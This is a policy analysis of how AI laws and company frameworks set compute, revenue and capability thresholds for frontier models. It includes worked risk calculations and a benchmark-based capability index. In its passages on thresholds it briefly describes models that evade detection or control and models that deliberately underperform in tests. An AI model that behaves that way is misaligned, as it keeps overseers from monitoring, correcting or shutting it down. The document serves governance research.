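California, New York and Illinois classify developers by training compute and revenue. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

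These rules sort developers into three classes. A developer that has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under them. A frontier developer with too little revenue to count as large must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, report serious safety incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

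At this last stage, the law brings in measured capability by requiring a large frontier developer's framework to describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. This resembles the two-step scheme of a compute filter followed by capability tests. But each company chooses its own capability thresholds, so two companies could test equally dangerous models, put them in different tiers and both comply with the law.

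The three laws also require developers to count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, in addition to the original training run. If legislators had followed the older advice to count pre-training alone, this compute would have been left out. The laws still exclude the compute a model uses while answering questions.

New York's law started out broader. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. JD Supra notes that it also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its knowledge or output, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The current text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause. Dropping the cost test widened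 the definition a little, at least on paper. Dropping the distillation clause was a loss, because it covered one of the main ways to get a capable model without much compute.

The same amendment changed which companies have the full duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group. Both states now use the same definition. The governor negotiated the amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York law applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and the public computing consortium Empire AI.

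Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two thresholds. It differs mainly by requiring large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
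|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for the full duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Way in for a model below the compute line | Capability test or designation | None in the definitions | None in the definitions | None in the definitions |
| Way out for a model above it | Rebuttal | None in the definitions | None in the definitions | None in the definitions |
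| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027, with the safety framework due from 2028 |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and commitments. It finds that governments increasingly agree on what developers should do but disagree on which developers to cover. All nine sets include a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some public disclosure. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state.

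California's legislators chose the narrow scope deliberately. The findings at the start of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, describe a need to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which may then require more legislation.

Waiting is easier to defend if the law's main purpose is to gather information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a law of this kind, in which companies disclose how they manage risk, public bodies check the claims, and later laws can build on the evidence. The report also lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. With a narrow scope, though,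 almost all of the evidence will come from a few rich companies, so officials will learn least about the small developers that the legislators expected to worry about later.

### Harm defined by outcome, coverage by inputs

The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

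Compute and revenue determine which models the laws cover, although neither measures how many people a model could hurt. The definition of harm determines which dangers those models' developers have to look for. This split makes sense because a company knows how much compute it plans to use, but it can't know in advance how many people its next model will injure.

Under California's law, a catastrophic risk must come from a frontier model, and a frontier model must have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model below that threshold therefore cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, even if it could help someone poison a city. Harm from such a model also does not count as a critical safety incident, which developers must report. The state encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

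The opposite error is to cover a very large but harmless model. Its developer then has to file a report and perhaps do a risk assessment, but the law does not require anyone to withhold a model because of its size.

The definition of harm also leaves out some dangers that covered models pose. The cyber part applies only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack, even if the criminal couldn't have carried it out alone. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, expert-level help to a person is enough to meet the definition.

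Another exclusion sets the baseline for uplift. A developer does not have to count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". Information from a textbook is therefore excluded, but information available only from a free open-weight model can still count. In the invented example from the first section, a new model raised beginners' success from 5% with an internet search to 20%. The exclusion's wording favours comparing the model with the search, so the developer could not excuse it by pointing out that a free rival already gets people to 18%. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not set a baseline for a model that does the work itself, such as running an attack.

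Every law discussed here requires the model to be general. The definition of a general-purpose model that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* requires significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. The American definitions require broad training data, a general design and adaptability. A specialised model for designing proteins may not meet these conditions, however much compute it used. The Commission could not then use Annex XIII to cover it, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

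### A small developer with a strong hacking model

Suppose a company with $100 million in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model turns out to be very good at breaking into networks.

The model was trained with five times the EU's compute threshold, so EU law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission, probably before training ends, whatever its revenue. It could try to rebut the presumption, but the ability to break into networks is the kind of characteristic that would defeat the rebuttal. The model ends up in the strict class, although the threshold measures only training compute and would also have covered a model trained with as much compute that could not hack.

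In California, New York and Illinois, the company has no duties because training the model took half the computing power set as the threshold. The model's hacking ability doesn't change this. Higher revenue wouldn't either, because revenue matters only for developers of frontier models, and their duties concern those models. This model would stay outside the rules even if a company with billions in sales bought the developer. If criminals used the model to cause $2 billion in damage, the company would not have to report the incident under these laws.

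If the company then improves the model with a long course of reinforcement learning, and total training compute reaches 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer in all three states. It must publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents. But its revenue is a fifth of the $500 million cutoff, so it doesn't have to write a safety framework, set a capability threshold or publish any assessment of catastrophic risk, and none of these rules requires it to test how well its model can hack.

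The state laws thus make a capability test compulsory only when both the compute and revenue thresholds are met, and a dangerous model from a small company meets neither. The EU does better on this case mainly because its compute threshold is lower. If the model were trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would escape the EU's presumption too, and whether it was covered would depend on the company's honesty or on the Commission noticing.

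### Two models restricted by name

The United States has also restricted specific models by name. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic said access to both stopped the same day. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

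Officials appear to have been worried about capability. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos in April after reports that it could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself, and the White House then considered reviewing such models before release. The executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. Without a law that set a threshold, the government applied existing export rules to particular products.

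Naming a model is fast and leaves no doubt about which model is covered. A directive could cover the small company's hacking model in a day, whatever the model's compute or the company's revenue. But other developers could not tell from the names alone whether an equally capable model would be next, or what to avoid when planning a new one. A list of names also misses new models with the same abilities until someone adds them.

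The EU also designates individual models, but the Commission has to apply published criteria, and the provider can ask for a reassessment. Those rules let other companies compare their own models with a designated one, but they also make a designation slower to impose and to lift. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, while a provider in Europe has to wait six months before it can ask the Commission to reconsider.

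### Proposals to change the basis

Members of Congress have proposed keeping the compute threshold but changing the test for companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, although the text misprints this as 10 times 26. Read literally, that is 260 operations, which would cover practically every model ever made. The bill defines two groups of frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

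| Group in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Averaged over three years, the lower revenue line is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the figure in the state laws. A company that has raised billions from investors and has only just begun to sell its product could be a large developer under the bill while still a small one in California. This answers much of the objection that revenue comes too late, but not all of it. A company that spent $3 billion on training and had not sold anything would still escape the larger duties, because it has to pass both lines.

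The bill would still not cover the small company in the example at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If further training took the model past 10^26, the company's revenue of $100 million a year would easily meet the revenue threshold, but the bill would cover it only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A company of that size probably would not have spent that much, since Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 training run cost about $70 million in 2024. The bill would let officials raise these thresholds later but not lower them, so they could not use that power to cover such a company.

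The bill also changes the definition of harm by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model must not help people develop. This would cover a hacker who directs the model step by step. But the bill counts only help "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that help from a free open-weight model is publicly available and that its own model therefore adds nothing. The bill also keeps the states' exclusion for information from sources other than foundation models, which implies a different baseline. Courts or officials would have to decide which baseline applies.

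Anthropic would use the definition of harm for a different purpose, to limit when the government could block a model. On 16 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by Politico that the company was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. Limiting that power to one department would rule out a repeat of the June restrictions, at least if they amounted to a suspension.

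The draft would require developers of frontier models to test them and publish the findings, and it would set a far higher standard, imminent risk, for stopping a release. It is reasonable to demand more evidence for a ban than for a test, but it is hard to show with a capability test that a risk is imminent. A judge could accept all the British test results for GPT-6 Astra and still find no imminent risk, because they did not show that anyone was about to use the model for an attack. The News International notes that reporters considered the standard high and pointed out that a company subject to the law had drafted it. The press accounts do not give the draft's definition of a frontier model, so it is unclear whether the small company would have to test its model at all.

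California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November that would move the choice of standards from companies to the state. According to a summary in Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. The cap would depend on what a model does rather than on its developer's size.

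If "all AI companies" is read literally, the small company would have to meet the state's standards and have its model tested. If legislators instead add the new duties to SB 53 and keep its definitions, nothing would change for the company until it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The recommendations need to specify which companies are covered, because a shutdown power limited to frontier models would not reach the smaller models described as a risk in SB 53's findings.

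A government that sets standards could also define the hazard levels itself, as is done with biosafety levels for laboratories. Officials might put every model that can carry out a complete attack on a defended company network in one level, specify a test for that ability, and require the same safeguards whoever made the model. Companies could then no longer set lenient thresholds for themselves, and a rating would mean the same thing at every developer.

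Official hazard levels would be harder to administer than today's rules. Officials would have to write tests for abilities that change every few months, and compete for the few hundred specialists who can write them. They would also have to decide which developers must have their models tested. If they used the 10^26-operation threshold, the small company's hacking model would never be assigned a level.

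## Writing a capability threshold

A government or company that sets risk tiers has to write down the ability that separates one tier from the next. It is better to start from a harm and work out what a model would have to do to cause it than to start from an existing test and choose a pass mark. A threshold built on an existing test describes whatever is easy to test.

### From a harm to an ability

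In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend that companies write the risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then judge each model mainly by its capabilities, which testers can measure more reliably than risk. American nuclear regulators also use risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

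The derivation has four steps.

1. Choose a level of harm that is unacceptable, stating both how bad it is and how likely it may become.
2. Describe how a model could contribute to that harm, from the attacker's first move to the damage.
3. Find the step that stops most attackers today and that a model could make easier.
4. State the ability that would make this step easy enough to push the risk over the limit.

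Nobody can settle the first step by calculation. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs in it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They think regulators have the best claim to decide. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The hundredfold gap leaves room for judgement where the estimates are poor.

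OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to choose which dangers to track, so some dangers never get a threshold. The model must have a plausible path to causing the harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not already do with older tools at that scale or cost, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts dangers that do not yet meet the criteria on a research list, which includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests. Requiring that the ability be measurable is practical, but it means a danger can lack a threshold simply because nobody knows how to test for it.

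### A cyber threat worked through

Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion by more than one percentage point. All the figures in this example are invented.

To cause that much damage, criminals have to choose a target that many others depend on, get into its network, reach the systems that matter, and keep them disabled while losses mount. Many criminals can write a convincing fake email, but far fewer can find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained network and use it to break in. This limits how many groups can attempt the attack.

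If n groups each make one attempt a year, and each attempt independently has a chance p of causing the damage, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10 groups that each have a 0.1% chance, P is about 1.0%. If a model writes better fake emails and raises each group's chance to 0.15%, P rises to about 1.5%. That increase of half a percentage point is within the limit. If a different model finds and exploits unknown flaws, so that 40 more groups can make an attempt with the same 0.1% chance, P rises from 1.0% to about 4.9%, an increase of nearly four percentage points.

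The threshold should therefore describe the second model's ability. It could read: "With ordinary tools and no expert guidance, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-maintained company networks." The same calculation gives a target for the safeguards. If they stopped 30 of the 40 new groups, the increase would fall to just under one point.

The 0.1% is the weak point because nobody knows the real figure to within a factor of ten. The second model would add only 0.4 points at 0.01%, and so need no extra safeguards, but it would add 30 points at 1%. A company that wanted to release the model would only have to argue for the lower figure. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, so they want these thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

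The exercise is still useful when the numbers are poor. It identified the ability that mattered, and would have done so with any of the three values of p. It also puts the assumptions in writing so outsiders can dispute them, and makes it harder for a company to wait until it has seen its new model's results before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI has two sets of thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). This second framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), and for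 loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, CB-2 covers novel ones, and another threshold covers the automation of AI research. The company revised the last two in 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table paraphrases the companies' wording.

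| Level | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons | AI research or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
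| OpenAI Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and runs novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
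| OpenAI Tier 1 | Matches public resources, or gives material help with known methods | Offers little beyond a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| OpenAI Tier 2 | Gives small organisations substantial uplift through the abilities listed under High | Same as High | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection |
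| OpenAI Tier 3 | Same as Critical | Same as Critical | Beats the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold | CB-1: known weapons. CB-2: novel weapons | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| Google DeepMind critical levels | Covered | Covered, with nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered, as machine-learning research |

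OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still used the existing Critical threshold when it rated Astra in September.

OpenAI may not have derived its capability thresholds from the harm it wants to prevent. Its newer document sets the bar for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, as the state laws do. In dollars, that is hundreds of times lower than the bar in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had worked back from the harm each time, the lower bar would probably have produced a lower threshold somewhere. Yet the newer document's top two tiers for biology have the same wording as the framework's High and Critical, and so does its top tier for hacking.

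Setting both thresholds at the same ability could be right for pathogens. A model either can or cannot guide a novice to a working pathogen, and once it can, the number of deaths depends on things that no threshold for the model controls. But this can't be true of every cyberattack, because it takes much less to cause $1 billion in damage than $200 billion, and a model might well be able to cause the smaller amount but not the larger.

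### A separate scale for each danger or one overall level

OpenAI rates each danger separately, so a model can be Critical for hacking and lower for AI research. This lets the company match safeguards to the danger. A model that is good at finding software flaws should be limited to vetted users and monitored for cyber misuse, but there is little point in blocking its answers about biological viruses if it has no capability in virology.

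Anthropic used to give more weight to a model's overall level. Its AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, gave each model a single label, and one sufficiently dangerous ability could raise it. A single label is easier to explain to customers and officials, but it doesn't show which ability caused the concern. Anthropic could still aim particular safeguards at that ability, so in practice the system was closer to rating each ability separately than it appeared.

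A threshold could also use an overall scale of general ability, without naming any specific danger. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits of this kind. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, starting with their ability to monitor the model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the thresholds would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

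Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Better predictions bring the figure closer to 1.

Perplexity is a rescaled form of the loss in Heim and Koessler's argument about compute, so a perplexity threshold skips the first link in their chain from compute to risk, the link between compute and loss. In the earlier illustration, this would raise the correlation with risk from 0.51 to 0.64. Like a compute threshold, it would also cover dangers nobody has listed.

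Perplexity would still be a poor way to choose safeguards. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one developer had removed virology from the training data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch's coverage, adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. At best, perplexity could serve as a first filter, as compute does.

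Separate scales also have a serious gap, because a company has to choose which dangers get one. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run a covert influence campaign. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with this better than testing before release. That is plausible, since a campaign depends on thousands of messages and the accounts that send them, which a developer can see only once people are using the model.

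### Few tiers or many

Each additional tier needs a test precise enough to distinguish it from the neighbouring tiers, and a duty that justifies the distinction. OpenAI cut its scale to two thresholds in 2025 so that each would correspond to specific commitments. The three tiers in the newer document do not add a threshold, because Tier 1 covers the models below the first one.

Tier 1 for cyber offence is very broad, however. It includes both a model that can only repeat public information and one that gives "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" using known methods. OpenAI's examples include campaigns against several organisations at once. An attack on a hospital using a known method could still do serious harm, even though the model that assisted it would be in Tier 1 rather than Tier 2.

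With few tiers, a model just below a line gets much weaker protection than one just above it, so a small measurement error can have large consequences. A company can reduce this problem by adding an intermediate stage. Google DeepMind (2025, updated 2026) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An intermediate stage gives a company time to prepare, but it also creates another line to argue about. Extra tiers are useful only where testers can tell which tier a model belongs in.

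### Who the user is

The same model can greatly help one person and be useless to another, so a threshold has to specify who is using it. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A threshold written for complete beginners, such as people who had never used a pipette, would be harder for a model to reach, and so more lenient.

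The Critical threshold concerns an expert who wants to make a novel agent. People with basic training far outnumber experts, so helping them would make attacks with known agents more frequent. Helping an expert might produce only one attack, but OpenAI thinks a novel agent as severe as the worst known ones could kill millions.

A model could reach the Critical threshold without reaching the High threshold below it. For example, a model might design dangerous proteins but give its results in a form only a specialist can use. It would not help a novice, so it would not meet the High threshold, but an expert might use it to create a novel threat, which would make it Critical. Testers who started with novices and stopped when they found no uplift would miss the Critical capability.

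There is also a gap between High and Critical. A model might save an expert years of work on a known pathogen without helping a novice. It would not reach High, which requires help to novices, or the expert part of Critical, which requires a novel threat. Tier 1 mentions lowering barriers for experts, so the model could fall in the lowest tier. The gap would close if the threshold for known weapons covered any user whose chance of success rose by more than a stated amount.

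For hacking, OpenAI's assumptions about the user change more sharply between tiers. Tier 2 covers what a small organisation could do with the model, while at Tier 3 the model does most of the work and a person supplies at most a goal. The danger at Tier 3 therefore doesn't depend on the user's skill. It may not depend on malice either, because a model with that ability could attack a system while pursuing a harmless goal.

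### The same model under different rules

Suppose a model can find flaws in company software and write working exploits for them automatically, but fails before it can complete an attack. If the flaws are useful in real operations, the model reaches OpenAI's High level, because that threshold has two alternative conditions and meeting either is enough. The model would fall short of the outcome in Meta's framework, which is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a fully patched company network that follows best practice. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so the model could not cross one. The company can still act without a threshold, as it did when it restricted Mythos over its hacking ability, but outsiders could not have predicted that decision from its policy.

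The companies also differ on AI research. OpenAI's example of Critical progress is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks, a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. If AI doubled the 2024 pace, the same improvement would take about 10 weeks instead of 20. That would meet Anthropic's threshold, assuming the same starting point, but fall well short of this part of OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI would probably classify it as High.

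Anthropic's threshold is also unusual in that it measures the pace of research at a company rather than the ability of one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. In a safety report released a day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, but if no existing model has met the threshold, it is unclear which one should move up a tier.

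OpenAI could sort the same model differently under its two documents. A model that is very good at assisting research but bad at hiding its actions might be High for self-improvement, yet it would not fit Tier 2 for loss of control, which describes a model that can also reliably evade detection. Someone who reads only that a model is "Tier 1 for loss of control" might wrongly conclude that it hardly speeds up AI research.

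### A review of twelve frameworks

Companies rarely publish how they derived their thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The reviewers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each policy from 0 to 100% on each criterion and gave more important criteria more weight. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

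| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so methods for closing much of the shortfall already exist. The companies are harder to blame for the rest, because the reviewers deliberately used a standard that older industries had taken decades to reach.

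Every company scored below 25% on the first step in deriving a threshold, which is defining how much risk it would accept. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and no company published the probability and severity of the risks it had modelled. Meta comes closest to the full procedure, since it starts from a catastrophic outcome, describes how someone could cause it, and lists abilities that would help. Without these steps, an outsider can't tell why a threshold isn't lower.

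The companies did even worse at finding dangers they had not already listed. None scored above 10%, and most scored zero. The reviewers also found that companies often kept the right to decide later, using phrases such as "may consider" even for a pause in development.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with careful but secret procedures would score badly. A company could also score well for defining a threshold even if it set the line far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, not the replacement it released in February 2026. The ranking is therefore less informative than the overall pattern. Every policy lacked a stated risk limit, and a few points of scoring would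 not change that.

### Vague words and exact numbers

The critics' main complaint is that the wording lets the company bound by the threshold decide where it lies. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help. In the invented example from the first section, a model raised beginners' success from 5 in 100 to 20 in 100. A company could honestly call that meaningful because success became four times as likely, or not meaningful because 80 of the 100 still failed, and neither reading would break the rule. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the broader complaint that the policy is not much of a commitment, and its author is especially worried about the cyber thresholds.

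Even wording that looks firm can change when a company applies it. The Critical cyber threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model exploits "without human intervention". When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached this threshold, its *Path to Astra* described it as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The paraphrase drops the requirement that the systems be critical, and it would allow a person to guide some of the steps. OpenAI may have been writing for a wider audience, and the looser version led to a stricter rating. A company that wanted to avoid a rating could just as easily rely on the literal wording.

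One argument against an exact number is that it would be false precision. A threshold might require that half of a group of biology graduates complete a set of laboratory steps with the model's help. Nobody knows how success in that exercise translates into attacks, so there is no good reason to choose 50% over 40%. A model that scores 49% is also about as dangerous as one that scores 51%. OpenAI therefore decides by what it calls a holistic judgement of all the evidence.

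This is a good argument against treating the number as a measurement of risk, but not against having a number. A speed limit has the same fault, since a car at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but drivers know in advance what they may do and the police know when to stop them. A capability threshold could likewise set a default, with reasons required for any departure. OpenAI and Anthropic already use numbers in their thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's refers to progress in a fifth of the time and Anthropic's to a doubling of the pace, although these numbers are no easier to derive from a quantity of harm.

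A company could remove much of the vagueness without setting a pass mark. It could specify what training the assumed novice has, how long that person gets, which tools count as ordinary, and what makes a network "reasonably hardened". Two groups of testers might still disagree about whether the help was meaningful, but they could not reach opposite results merely because one had recruited graduate students and the other office workers.

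Companies have a legal reason to avoid such exact thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. An exact threshold makes a violation easy to prove, while a company that promises to respond to "meaningful" uplift can nearly always argue that it complied. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds in cyber tests.

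## Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

Evaluators can measure a model's general capability by combining its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. To measure a dangerous capability, they have to give the model, or a person using it, a task that resembles part of the harm. The EU AI Act relies on general measurement because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Companies' thresholds for hacking and weapons require tests of dangerous capability.

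### An index of general capability

The Act doesn't say which benchmarks to use for this comparison. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a four-step method that would fill this gap. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it gives the views of outside experts rather than the Commission's.

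1. Choose a varied set of benchmarks that are public, widely used and cheap to run.
2. Run many models on them, both weak and strong.
3. Use the pattern of scores to work out a weight for each benchmark, then add up each model's weighted scores.
4. Compare a new model's total with that of a reference model, which the regulator has picked as a borderline case.

The paper suggests six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has hard questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a set of math problems, and HumanEval has short programming exercises. SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test whether a model can work by itself on software and machine-learning projects, and the paper suggests using only part of each of these two to save money. As a rough guide, it treats a benchmark as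 too burdensome if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days.

The weights come from principal component analysis (PCA). The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, all the weights are positive, and the sum can serve as a measure of general capability. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the variation left over from the earlier ones.

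For a model that scores x₁ on the first benchmark, x₂ on the second and so on up to x_k, the index is

index = w₁(x₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(x₂ − m₂)/s₂ + … + w_k(x_k − m_k)/s_k

where m is a benchmark's average, s its spread and w its weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with the first four benchmarks, and simplified the result to

index = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

where a, b, c and d are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each between 0 and 1. For illustration, they took OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the threshold at 0.99. The table works through two models with invented scores.

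| Benchmark | Weight | Model A's score | Weighted | Model B's score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Total | | | 6.52 | | 6.16 |
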